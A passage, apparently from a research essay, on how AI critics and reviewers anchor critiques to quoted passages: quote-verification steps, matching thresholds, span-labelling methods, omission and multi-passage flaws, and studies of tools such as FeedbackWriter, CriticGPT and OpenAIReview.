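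A few of the rejected comments show that a single highlighted passage can leave out relevant context. In one, an AI reviewer warned about a possible problem with some input, and the developer replied that the code checked for it four lines above. A developer who knows the code can see this at once, but a rater who looks only at the highlighted line might accept the mistaken warning.

Companies' figures vary just as widely. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a resolution rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags violations of the company's written coding guidelines. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company accepted and implemented 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. After the company introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. In one project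 the time fell by about half, so other changes at the company may have affected the average. Time to closure also includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of search effort.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

Lu and colleagues ran a randomized trial of FeedbackWriter, an AI tool for essay grading, in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. They randomly assigned the assistants, along with their classes, to grade the first assignment with or without the AI's help, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without the AI had the same screen layout and could attach comments to any passage they selected.

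Comments were attached to passages in both groups. The trial tested the combined effect of the AI's highlights, its judgments on each grading criterion and its suggested comments, so it can't show what the highlights alone contributed. No group received the same AI feedback as a separate list.

Assistants with AI wrote more comments in about the same time. On first drafts, they averaged 10.5 comments per essay for the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without AI, and 15.1 for the second, compared with 7.5. Their students' revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher after adjustment for first-draft quality and other factors. However, the same kind of GPT-4o system produced both the suggestions and the scores, so students who followed its advice would tend to score well even where the advice was wrong. Scores on a later test of the course material did not differ reliably between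 the groups.

Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* says that the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments (more exactly, they kept 88.7%). The AI's judgment on each criterion, unlike the comment boxes, was already filled in, so an assistant who did nothing counted as agreeing. The figure may therefore overstate how often the assistants would have reached the same judgment alone, although they said they formed their own view first. An expert who scored 60 of the essays agreed with the AI 84.6% of the time.

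The wording of the criteria seems to have mattered a lot. Assistants reversed an average of 4.7 judgments per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second, for which the instructors had made the criteria more explicit. Growing trust in the AI is unlikely to explain the drop, because different assistants had the AI's help on the second assignment.

Assistants moved the AI's highlights only 11 times across 703 essays. This doesn't show that the highlights were accurate, because the assistants said they used them to find the relevant sentences and saw no point in correcting them afterwards. When they disagreed with the AI, some went back to the highlighted passage and read the text around it. These accounts suggest that highlights helped assistants find the relevant text, but the trial did not measure whether they did.

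In the interviews, assistants also said they found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked something as missing from a student's essay, but harder to notice when it wrongly approved an essay. One said that such an approval might lead them to skip over a problem. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making the AI stricter, which would mean more false flags for assistants to reject.

### Comments acted on and flaws missed

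A code change after a comment doesn't prove that the code had a flaw, because the author may have made a harmless edit to get the reviewer's approval. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) similarly warns that resolution rates record what happened in the review process, and that researchers need further checks before treating them as evidence of repair.

A rejection also doesn't prove that the comment was false. Google had a check for a Java function that fills values into a message and accepts only one kind of placeholder, "%s". About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team added an explanation of this restriction to the warning, without changing the warning's position.

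Missed flaws are even harder to count. Distefano and colleagues report that engineers acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's warnings and that the company knew of about 11 bugs the tool had missed. That count could include only bugs that somebody found another way, such as through a security review or a report from outside the company.

Suppose a code change has ten flaws, an AI reviewer comments on four of them, and the author fixes three of those four. The field data would show that the author acted on 75% of the comments, whether human reviewers went on to find the other six flaws or stopped looking because of the comments.

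## Checking that quoted passages exist

A computer can check whether the words quoted in a critique appear in the output, but a person usually has to determine whether the critique is true.

Quotations need checking because a language model writes them as it writes everything else, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, rather than by copying and pasting. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) explains that these models have no built-in way to refer to a part of their input. The models also tend to "fix" text as they reproduce it, correcting typos, changing capital letters and sometimes even correcting false statements.

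The last habit is a problem for a critic because it often has to quote false passages. A critic that has read the trial report might quote the summary as "The trial enrolled 240 adults" when the summary gives the number as 420. The quotation would then leave out the error that the critique is about.

Quotations can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example from the trial summary | Can comparing strings catch it? |
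|---|---|---|
| Invented passage | The critic quotes "No participants received a placebo", which the summary doesn't contain. | Yes |
| Altered passage | The critic quotes "the 16 people who dropped out", but the summary says 18. | Yes |
| Wrong occurrence | The critique concerns the second mention of "blood pressure", but the highlight is on the first. | Yes, if the critic also supplies the surrounding words |
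| Real passage that doesn't show the flaw | The critic quotes "half took the new drug" and comments that the trial had no placebo group. | No |

In the last example, the quotation is exact but stops just before the words "and half a placebo". A rater who sees the passage highlighted in the full sentence can reject the critique immediately, but one who reads only the quotation might believe it.

### A quote check, step by step

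A quote check can work as follows:

1. Normalize the quotation and the output. The software replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, removes any spaces around hyphens, and replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones. It records where each character came from, so that it can place the highlight correctly in the original text.
2. Search for an exact match. If there is only one, attach the critique to it.
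3. If there are several matches, compare the words before and after each one with the context that the critic supplied.
4. If there is no match, find the most similar passage and accept it only if its similarity is above a stated threshold.
5. If the passage still fails, repair the quotation, reject the critique, or show the critique without an anchor.

Normalizing the text first solves a common problem, which is that a quote may differ from the source only in details such as spacing. Semin and colleagues tested a model that wrote "Saint-Gaudens" where the source had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. An exact search doesn't find that quote until the software removes the spaces. But normalizing too much can hide real differences. Deleting punctuation turns 1.5 into 15, and deleting the spaces at the start of a line of Python may change what the program does.

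The software also needs to search the version of the document that the rater will see. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for an AI conference. The system gave the model each paper as both a PDF and converted text, because the model had misread equations and tables in early tests with the PDF alone. If a critic quotes a conversion error, the quotation will pass a check against the converted text but won't appear in the PDF.

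The third step matters for the phrase "blood pressure", which appears twice in the trial summary, at positions 40 and 118. Suppose a critic quotes it and comments that the summary omits how far it fell. If the critic also copied "twelve weeks" as the preceding words, only the second mention matches. An approximate position can also identify the right mention. If the critic gives 121, that is 3 characters from the second mention and 81 from the first. If the critic supplies neither, the software should request context or leave the critique without an anchor, since choosing the first match would be a guess.

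### Why approximate matching can accept a changed digit

Approximate matching usually starts by counting edits, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. One common measure is:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer string)

Now take the summary's phrase "the 18 people who dropped out before week twelve", which is 48 characters long, and assume that 18 is correct. Here are two ways a critic might misquote it:

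| Quotation | Edits | Similarity | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the 16 people who dropped out before week twelve" | 1 | 97.9% | Yes |
| "the 18 people who dropped out before week 12" | 6 | 87.5% | No |

A 95% threshold accepts the changed number but rejects the harmless change of style, and an 85% threshold accepts both. No threshold accepts only the harmless change, because the measure counts characters regardless of their meaning.

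If the comment on the first quotation is "The trial report gives 18, not 16", then the critique is wrong because of the misquotation. The software would highlight a correct sentence next to a comment about an error it doesn't contain. An attentive rater would see "18" in the highlight and dismiss the critique, but a hurried one might lower the score.

Negations cause the same problem. If capitalization is ignored, "Not every participant completed the study" is 90.2% similar to the summary's "Every participant completed the study", although it means the opposite. A safer check would require numbers, negations, names and units to match exactly, and allow small differences only in the remaining words. This rule would also reject "week 12" unless the software converts number words to digits, but a missing highlight does less harm than one based on a false quotation.

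### Repairing, rejecting or showing the critique without an anchor

The software can repair a quotation by replacing the critic's version with the words in the output. This works for "week 12", but not for "the 16 people", because that critique depends on the wrong number. In that case the software could send the real passage back to the critic and ask whether the critique still holds.

The simplest approach is to reject every critique that fails the check, which suits tasks where losing an item does little harm. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant errors in published papers to test their reviewing system. They accepted a planted error only if the passage to be changed, as the model quoted it, matched the original file and the edited paper still compiled. When a planted error fails, the model can propose another, but a rejected critique may have been the only warning of a real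 flaw.

Rejecting critiques that fail the quote check raises precision, the share of critiques that are correct, only if false critiques misquote more often than correct ones. Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques, of which 60 are correct, and that 6 of the correct ones and 14 of the false ones fail the check. Rejecting those 20 leaves 54 correct critiques out of 80, so precision rises from 60% to 67.5%, but a tenth of the correct critiques are lost. If 12 correct and 8 false critiques fail instead, which is a fifth of each group, precision stays at 60% and 12 correct critiques are lost. Developers should have people judge a sample of the failed critiques before deciding to discard them all.

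If a critique's quotation isn't in the report, the critique can still be shown without an anchor and labelled "quotation not found". This keeps the critique's warning and spares raters from searching a long report for words that aren't there, but they still have to read and judge the critique.

### Ways of pointing to a passage

How often the check fails depends partly on how the critic has to identify a passage. Semin and colleagues compared several methods:

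- Copying: the model writes out the words of each span, and the software searches for them. The model can also say which occurrence it means, such as the second.
- Positions: the model gives the numbers of the first and last characters. In a variant, the software inserts position numbers into the text before the model reads it.
- Tags: the model copies the whole text and puts markers around each span.
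- Restricted copying: the model copies the words, but the software blocks any token that would take the quotation away from the input text.

The researchers tested these methods on four tasks: labelling the names of people, places and organizations, marking grammatical errors by learners of English, marking translation errors, and finding word patterns in random sequences of about 100 words. In the last task, the model had to mark only some occurrences of a pattern, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" came before it.

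The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, run without step-by-step reasoning. Scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, based on how many characters the model's spans share with the correct spans. A shared character counts only if the model also chose the right category.

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation errors | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
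| Positions | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Copying | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Copying, with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| Restricted copying | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| Restricted copying, with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

The model often disagreed with people about what was a translation error, which lowers its score even when every quotation is exact. The low scores for translation errors therefore don't mean that nearly nine in ten quotations failed. The word patterns have a definite right answer, so that task is the best test of whether the model points to the right place.

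Positions did worst because a language model processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the number of characters in each one. The positions it gave often fell in the middle of words or outside the text. Almaghout and colleagues had the same problem with their models' positions.

A wrong position is also harder to detect than a wrong quotation. Almost any pair of numbers within the length of the text selects real characters, so if a critic gives only positions, the software has nothing to check them against. If the critic gives both the words and the position, the software can check one against the other.

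Adding an occurrence number helped with repeated spans, raising the word-pattern score from 42.8 to 70.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 48.4 to 76.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It gave no clear benefit on names and translation errors, where most spans are unique. Language models count occurrences unreliably, so copying a few neighbouring words may work better for prose, although Semin and colleagues didn't test this.

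Tags gave the most consistent results across tasks, but they require the model to reproduce the entire text. With the formats used in the experiment, the length of the answer in characters is roughly:

tags = *n* + 28*m*

positions = 17*m*

copying = 13 + *m*(29 + *l*)

Here *n* is the length of the text, *m* is the number of spans and *l* is their average length. An average example in the translation task takes about 312 characters with tags, 107 with copying and 37 with positions. For ten spans of 50 characters in a report of 100,000 characters, tags would take about 100,280 characters and copying 803. These figures leave out the critic's comments, which would be the same length with any method.

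The copied text around a tag can contain mistakes too, so Semin and colleagues treat the tag's position as an estimate. If the tagged words aren't where expected, their software searches the whole text and chooses the nearest occurrence. This recovers spans that a stricter program would discard.

When Qwen3-8B could reason step by step before answering, its score for positions rose from 19.1 to 69.8 on names and from 34.1 to 67.6 on word patterns. With numbers inserted in the text, it reached 93.5 on word patterns. But the model sometimes listed every character in the text and reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before it gave an answer. Larger recent models probably misquote less than this small one, but a developer can easily measure the rate by running the quote check on a few hundred critiques.

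### Making misquotation impossible

Restricted copying prevents invented and altered passages. In LogitMatch, Semin and colleagues' version, the model writes freely until it starts a quotation. The quotation's first token must occur in the text, and each later token must either continue the text from that point or close the quotation. If the text says "The trial enrolled 420 adults", the model can follow "420" with "adults" or close the quotation, but it can't write "patients".

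Before LogitMatch, Menick, Trębacz and colleagues (2022) used a similar restriction in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions and supported each answer with a passage from a web page, and they restricted its output so that the passage had to be verbatim. They also warned that an answer can have supporting evidence and still be false. CriticGPT's search procedure, as McAleese and colleagues describe it, forces the critic to open a quotation but not to copy the code exactly.

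Restricted copying guarantees that the quoted words exist, but it didn't always produce better spans. It raised Qwen3-8B's grammar score from 12.1 to 17.4. Semin and colleagues also report an improvement on names, but Qwen3-8B's score on that task fell slightly, from 74.1 to 73.3, and the larger Llama 3.3's score fell from 81.7 to 79.8. The names and grammar texts had unusual spaces around punctuation, so normalizing spaces might have achieved some of the same gain.

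Restricting a critic to copying text from the output can also hide a warning sign. If an unrestricted critic makes up a passage, the quote check fails and the software can flag the critique. If nothing in the output supports its complaint, a restricted critic still has to quote real text, and the rater sees an exact quotation attached to a baseless claim. A developer who uses restricted copying should therefore give the critic an explicit way to say that no passage fits or to withdraw the critique.

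Restricting a model's output also requires control over the probabilities from which it chooses each token. GPT-5-mini doesn't expose them, so Semin and colleagues couldn't use LogitMatch with it. With such models, developers have to search the source text for the quotation afterwards.

### Real passages without the alleged flaw

Most false critiques that pass a quote check will quote real passages that don't show the alleged flaw. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common these are. The researchers asked six language models to mark errors in texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, and to mark propaganda techniques in news articles. For each mark, the model wrote a reason and copied the marked words, and software then searched the text for them.

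The researchers checked 216 of the marks by hand, without knowing which model had made them:

| Verdict | Marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 | 49.5% |
| Partially correct | 20 | 9.3% |
| Real problem, wrong category | 27 | 12.5% |
| Incorrect | 57 | 26.4% |
| Impossible to decide | 5 | 2.3% |

About a quarter of the marks were wrong. One was based on a model's false claim that the data contained no wind speeds. Another, on a description of a football match, came with the explanation that the description agreed with the data. Comparing strings can't catch either mistake. A program might look for explanations that describe no error, but it would need to interpret them.

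The rate of incorrect marks varied widely between models. GPT-4o made 16 incorrect marks out of 36, while o3-mini made only 2 out of 36. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current critics should do better. The tasks were also hard for people. The researchers checked 108 marks that paid crowdworkers had made on the texts generated from data, and judged 45% correct and 29% incorrect.

*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between valid and correct spans in translation. Its error detector has to copy spans from the translation and discards invalid ones at the end. On Chinese–English translations, the best version had an F1 of 33.8 and a recall of nearly 70%, which implies a precision of about 22%, so roughly four in five of the words it marked were not in errors that people had marked. Some of those words may still have been errors, since human raters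 miss some too.

Checks on references have the same limit, because they can show that a cited work exists but not that a review's argument is sound. Biswas and colleagues tested the 1,356 citations in 100 of their AI system's reviews. A detection tool flagged two as fake and eight as uncertain. The researchers looked up these ten and found that nine were genuine and one named the wrong venue. Yet respondents to a survey about the conference considered the AI reviews somewhat more likely than human reviews to contain technical errors.

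### Could a verified quotation make a false critique more convincing?

Raters might take a quotation that has passed the check as a sign that the critique is right. This seems most likely if the software puts a green tick or the word "verified" next to the whole critique.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. The models could quote the story, and software marked each quotation to show the judge whether it had found the words in the text. Without the marks, the judge couldn't have told a real quotation from an invented one.

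The model defending the wrong answer could also quote real passages that seemed to support that answer. Its opponent could then quote the passages it had left out. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. That comparison tests the effect of having an opponent, so it doesn't show whether the marks made false arguments more persuasive.

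A rater who reads one critic's comments has no opponent to supply the context a quotation leaves out, but can usually read the output to find it. For the critique about the placebo group, the rater only has to read to the end of the sentence. A misleading quotation from a long source document is more dangerous because it takes more effort to check. Software can reduce the danger by showing a few sentences on each side of the quotation.

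Two experiments described earlier suggest that the effect could be helpful or harmful. In the study by Jain and colleagues, quoted evidence without the AI's verdict helped raters when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw supporting facts highlighted in an answer recognized fewer of the wrong answers. A critique resembles the highlighted answers in that its evidence comes with a conclusion. But neither study used critiques or told participants that software had verified a quotation.

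Researchers could test how a verification mark affects raters by showing two groups the same false critiques with exact quotations, and including the mark for only one group. If the mark makes raters accept more of these critiques, a label that describes only the quotation, such as "this passage appears in the summary", may be safer than "verified". The software could also mark only the quotations that fail the check.

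### What a list loses without quotations

The quote check used for anchored critiques also works for a list if each item quotes the output. With anchoring, the software also has to find the passage to highlight it, and the rater sees the output's own words. If a critic misquotes "18" as "16", an anchored comment appears beside the real number. A list without a quote check displays "16", and the rater has to look up the sentence to find the mistake.

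A program can check little if the critiques contain no quotations. Comparing strings won't help decide whether "The number of participants is wrong" is true. Software could search the output for numbers and names that a critique mentions, but a missing one isn't always an error. A correct critique of the trial summary would mention 240, which appears only in the trial report.

Saunders and colleagues tried a highlighting method that looks for the longest string shared by the critique and the text. This can help a rater find a passage, but it can't verify that the passage exists, because a false critique may repeat many of the text's words and a correct one may paraphrase them.

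Requiring a quotation for every critique would restore the check, but it would pressure the critic to attach passages to critiques that don't correspond to any text in the output. Those critiques need a separate label so that the software doesn't reject them as misquotations.

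## Omissions and other flaws that no single passage contains

A critic that has to quote the output can easily report a wrong number. It has more trouble when something is missing from the output, when two distant passages conflict, or when the output as a whole is at fault, for example because it answers the wrong question. The trial summary and a program that analyses the same trial could have all of these problems:

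| Flaw | In the trial summary | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It doesn't mention dizziness. | It never checks whether the data file is empty, and crashes if it is. |
| Conflict between passages | One sentence reports no dropouts and another reports 18. | One file saves patients' weights in pounds and another reads them as kilograms. |
| Whole-output flaw | The user asked whether the drug was safe, and the summary only describes whether it worked. | The user asked for results that update as new data arrive, and the program runs once and stops. |

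Whether a flaw has a single location can depend on what the rater can see. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined machine-translated test questions in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. In the Danish version of a legal question, a piece of land measures 200 acres at first and 200 hectares later, an area about two and a half times as large. A rater who has only the Danish text needs both passages to notice the problem and can't tell which is right. A rater who also has the English original, which gives the area in acres, can highlight just the word for hectares.

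Every summary leaves out most of its source, so omitting a side effect such as dizziness is a flaw only if readers need to know about side effects. The rater has to decide whether they do, and also check that the summary doesn't mention the dizziness.

### What can happen when a critic must quote

Suppose the software accepts a critique only if it quotes the summary. A critic that detects the missing dizziness could drop the critique, leaving the flaw unflagged. It could instead quote a loosely related passage, such as "blood pressure had fallen further in the drug group". That statement is correct, so a hurried rater might dismiss the critique as a false flag. If the form is pre-filled with error marks, the correct words also count as an error until the rater removes the mark. The critic could also quote the entire summary, which would pass a quote check but wouldn't help the rater find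 anything, and the highlight would cover more specific ones.

CriticGPT's search procedure shows how software can push a critic towards dropping such critiques. McAleese and colleagues explain in their appendix that, between rounds of the search, the software deletes the critique's last paragraph if that paragraph contains no quotation. This step would remove a closing remark that the program being reviewed takes the wrong approach. General remarks also earn none of the procedure's bonus for quotations.

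McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, which they acknowledge may be hard to locate or explain. Most of their programs were short, and the critic could not work with several files or navigate a larger project. Their results therefore can't show how many bugs of this kind a critic misses because it has to attach each critique to a quoted passage. Conflicts like the one between pounds and kilograms are most likely in the larger projects they left out.

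OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, also requires an exact quotation for every comment. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reproduces its instructions. The tool checks a scientific paper one passage at a time for eight kinds of problem. Two of these involve missing information: a derivation that skips an important step, and a method too vague for others to reproduce. In both cases the tool can quote the incomplete passage.

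If a paper never mentions side effects, no single passage contains that flaw. The instructions tell the model to be lenient about claims that the paper may justify later, and not to flag notation that the paper may introduce later. This is sensible because the model hasn't read the rest of the paper yet, but it gives the model a reason to wait at every passage, and no later step checks whether the missing information appeared. The last step that handles the comments only removes duplicates and weak comments and merges related ones. Developers could add a step that checks the finished notes on the paper for missing information.

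### Who raises problems with a paper as a whole

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also compared AI comments with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. The AI comments came from three review tools combined. The researchers converted all the comments into numerical representations of their meaning, had an algorithm sort them into ten clusters, and merged these by hand into five groups:

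| Group of comments | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 39% | 61% |
| Paper-level problems, including novelty | 80% | 20% |
| Notation and other surface details | 39% | 61% |
| Claims | 38% | 62% |
| Experiments | 32% | 68% |
| Mathematics and derivations | 35% | 65% |

People wrote 39% of the comments but 80% of those about the whole paper, so a human comment was about six times as likely as an AI comment to be about the whole paper. One typical human comment said that a paper had limited novelty because it combined two existing models. The AI comments were more often about technical details.

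This could mean AI reviewers are worse at judging a whole paper, but several features of the study's design could also explain it. Every AI comment had to include a quoted passage. None of OpenAIReview's eight checks covers novelty. The tools received only the first ten pages of each paper. OpenAIReview's instructions include text from the paper under review but no earlier work to compare it with, so a model would have to recognize from memory that an idea was old.

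The comparison also left out the part of OpenAIReview's output where paper-level critiques are most likely to appear, the paragraph of overall feedback that opens each review and requires no quotations. The researchers excluded it because they considered its quality a separate question. In their example, a review of a paper about a language model called FLAN, the tool used this paragraph to criticize the paper as a whole, questioning whether it uses "zero-shot" too broadly, whether its comparison with another model is fair, and whether others could reproduce its results. The tool produced these criticisms even though it reads only the paper's first 8,000 characters when writing this paragraph.

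One example can't show how good these paragraphs usually are, and this one contains no criticism of the paper's novelty. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* cites earlier work in which GPT-4's feedback on full papers emphasized their broader implications but gave too little weight to novelty. So AI reviewers may be able to write about a whole paper when the format lets them, but still be weak at judging whether its ideas are new.

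The 80% figure is therefore poor evidence about what the models can do. Anchoring probably explains part of the gap, but measuring how much would take a direct test. Researchers could give one model the same papers under two sets of instructions, both including a question about novelty, that differ only in whether a quotation is required or optional. Experts would then count the valid paper-level critiques from each version.

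### Conflicts that need wider context

Anchored critics seem to do better on problems that involve several passages. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* planted errors in papers and measured how many each tool found. The table compares OpenAIReview with a single prompt that asked for all the problems in a paper. Both used GPT-5.5 and had to quote a passage with each comment.

| Planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by OpenAIReview |
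|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local error in mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% |

A reader can catch local errors within a single equation, but the other kinds require context from a paragraph or the whole paper. OpenAIReview did best on the errors that need context. As it reads, it keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations, assumptions and claims, so it can compare a passage with something many pages earlier. The researchers think this is why it gained a lot on these errors but little on local mathematics. OpenAIReview also writes many more comments than the single prompt does, which they say could account for some of the gain.

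The tool found most of these errors despite having to quote one passage, but the test suits critics that quote. The researchers planted each error by changing one passage, and counted it as found only if a comment's quotation closely matched the changed text and its explanation described the same error. If they had changed the number of dropouts in the trial summary from 0 to 18, a comment that described the contradiction but quoted "Every participant completed the study" would not have counted. The researchers also planted no whole-output flaws, so the test can't show whether a critic would notice that a paper answers the wrong question.

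### Noticing that something is missing

Where to display an omission critique matters only if the critic has noticed the omission. A critic can sometimes recognize a false statement just by reading it, but to find an omission it has to compare the output with a source or a set of requirements. The full title of *AbsenceBench* (June 2025) states that language models "can't tell what's missing". Models have improved a great deal since then, so developers should measure current critics before relying on that conclusion.

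Older systems produced many false alarms. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) tested a method designed to mark words in a source text that a translation had left out. Two language experts for each language pair checked the marks against the source and the translation. Real omissions accounted for 36.3% of the marked words in one language pair and 13.8% in the other. Many of the other marks pointed to a different kind of translation error, so they could still have led a rater to a flaw. The method is too old to indicate how precise a modern critic would be.

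Omission rates are also harder to measure than rates of invented content. A researcher can look for invented content in the trial summary by checking each of its five sentences against the trial report, but to look for omissions, the researcher first has to list the facts the summary should have included. If only the dizziness is missing, the omission rate is 25% with a list of four facts and 5% with a list of 20. A comparison of missing and invented facts in AI-written medical notes would have the same problem, so its rates would mean little without the list of required facts.

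Tests of how well critics locate errors may leave out omissions. Thellmann and colleagues tested critics on 1,407 translations with known errors, drawn only from pairs of good and bad translations that differed by one continuous edit. The errors include added content but no omitted content, and the researchers suggest studying errors that involve several spans in future work. A critic could do well on this set without being able to find an omission or a conflict between passages. An experiment on format that used only errors like these would test anchored critiques on the flaws that suit them best.

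### False claims that something is missing

A critic can also claim that something is missing when it isn't, or when the output doesn't need it. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted against 283 comments. An AI model sorted these by probable fault and classed 43 (15%) as unreasonable requests for detail, a group that includes complaints about information the reviewed paper gives elsewhere, such as in an appendix. Nobody asked the users for their reasons, so the figure is only a rough guide.

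Rejecting a false claim of this kind takes more work than rejecting one about a sentence. A rater can check whether the summary has the wrong number of participants by comparing one number in the summary with one in the report. But the rater has to read the whole summary to confirm that it never mentions dizziness, since it might say "light-headedness" instead. Neither a highlight nor a list can shorten this search.

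For large outputs, the search can be impractical. The 82 scientific papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* averaged 8,820 words and had a median of 18 code files, though one had 8,285 files. The scientists who assessed the AI reviews found that the AI reviewers often lost track of material across long papers and supplements. This was one of three weaknesses that accounted for most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms. A reviewer that misses part of a supplement might easily report that material as missing from the paper.

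Software can make such claims easier to check by showing where the critic searched and the closest passages it found. For the dizziness critique, it could show every sentence about patients' health so the rater can see whether any covers the side effect. This helps only if the search finds the right sentences, so the rater should still be able to search the whole text.

### Tags, source passages and insertion points

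Translation researchers have had to solve part of this problem because translations can leave words out. The [missing] tag in Error Span Annotation lets raters record an omission without highlighting correct words, but it doesn't identify what is missing or where it belongs. Two raters could tag the same translation for different omissions, and their marks would appear to agree. If a critic placed the tag in advance, the rater would have to work out what was missing.

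Thellmann and colleagues instead had professional translators mark omissions in the source text. The translators reviewed 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages, and normally highlighted an error in the translation along with the corresponding words in the English original. They highlighted only the English words if the translation had left something out, and only the translation if it had added something. Saunders and colleagues had a similar rule for critiques about missing information.

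Marking the missing information in the source shows the rater exactly what the output omits, and software can check that the quoted words appear there. But this method requires room on the screen for both documents, and a rater may not have a source for an essay or an answer written from general knowledge. The highlight also shows only that the source contains the information, so the rater still has to check that the output lacks it.

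It can also complicate the measurement of agreement. Thellmann and colleagues' main measure compares the positions of marks in the translation, and treats marks without a position there as errors. Suppose a translator marks nine mistranslations and one omission, and an AI critic marks exactly the same ten errors. If the calculation includes the omission, it counts the nine mistranslations as matches, the critic's omission as a false flag and the translator's omission as a missed error. The F1 score is then:

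F1 = (2 × 9) / (2 × 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.90

Perfect agreement would therefore score 0.90 instead of 1. A critic that marked the nine mistranslations but missed the omission would score 18 / 19, or about 0.95. On such a measure, a critic scores higher by missing an omission than by reporting it correctly. Researchers can avoid this by comparing omissions separately, using their positions in the source.

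The software could instead mark the place where the missing content should go. The trial summary could mention dizziness after its second sentence, so the software could store a span that starts and ends at position 170, right after the full stop, and show the rater a small symbol there with the comment beside it. This helps when someone has to correct the text, and it works well in code, where, for example, a check for an empty file has to come before the program uses the data.

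In prose, though, the right place is often a matter of taste. The missing mention of dizziness could equally well go after the sentence about dropouts, and two raters who chose different places would appear to disagree. The usual measures of overlap also fail on an insertion point. The one Thellmann and colleagues used divides the number of shared characters by the length of the shorter span, which here would be zero. Their translators also wrote a corrected version of each translation, with as few changes as possible. Comparing the two versions shows where the translator put the missing words, but writing a correction takes more time than placing a mark.

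### Linking several passages to one critique

A critique that points out a conflict between passages needs an anchor for each one, or the rater still has to search for the rest. OpenAIReview anchors each comment to only one passage. In the review of the FLAN paper, one comment quotes a claim about how often the model beat its competitor, then explains that the abstract and introduction leave out an important condition. The reader has to find those other passages without a link.

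The AI reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a format that doesn't tie a criticism to a single passage. Each criticism starts with one claim, followed by several quotations, each with its own comment. The quotations can come from the reviewed paper, its supplements, its code or an outside source.

In one example, the claim was that a program lacked a safeguard. The program performs a calculation that can fail if a table of numbers, called a matrix, has certain properties. The reviewer quoted three passages:

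1. A sentence in the paper that describes the calculation. The reviewer commented that the paper mentions no step to keep it stable.
2. The line of code that passes the matrix to a standard software library. The reviewer commented that the code doesn't check the matrix first.
3. A warning in the library's documentation about matrices that cause errors.

None of these passages is wrong in itself, but together they show where the safeguard should be and why the program needs it. A rater could therefore look for a check in the lines before the calculation. The three quotations don't show whether another file checks the matrix earlier, so the rater may still have to search the rest of the code.

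Linked passages also give the rater more to read, and more quotations may make a weak claim look well supported. The reviewers' developers report that 95.5% of the criticisms from a public tool built on the same script were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 57.6% for OpenAIReview. This comparison doesn't show that the linked quotations caused the difference, because the tools differ in other ways and one tool's developers ran the comparison.

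### A separate field for the whole output

Flaws in the output as a whole don't belong to any one passage, so the simplest solution is a separate field for general comments. Many tools already offer one alongside highlights. Pearmut, the translation tool by Zouhar and Kocmi, lets raters mark errors, give a score from 0 to 100 and write free-form comments. An evaluator can also add scales for qualities such as appropriateness, which may not be visible in any single passage.

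There is some evidence that raters judge better when they can respond to the whole output as well as to passages. Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark errors and then choose an overall score, and compared those scores with ones calculated from the marks alone. The calculated scores were worse, and the researchers concluded that combining marks with an overall score was best. An overall score can reflect flaws that raters didn't or couldn't highlight. But it can also correct for a formula that gives every major error the same weight, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from flaws in the output as a whole. The study also used marks and scores from people, not AI critiques.

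A general field is a short critique list, so it has the same disadvantages as a list. The critic may fill it with vague remarks, and people may ignore it, as software developers did with most of the general AI comments that Sun and colleagues studied. To discourage vagueness, the tool's developers could reserve the field for flaws that no single passage shows and ask the critic to name the requirement that the output does not meet. They could also place the field above the text, since a rater who learns that a summary answers the wrong question may not need to check its details.

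### Lists or a checklist of requirements

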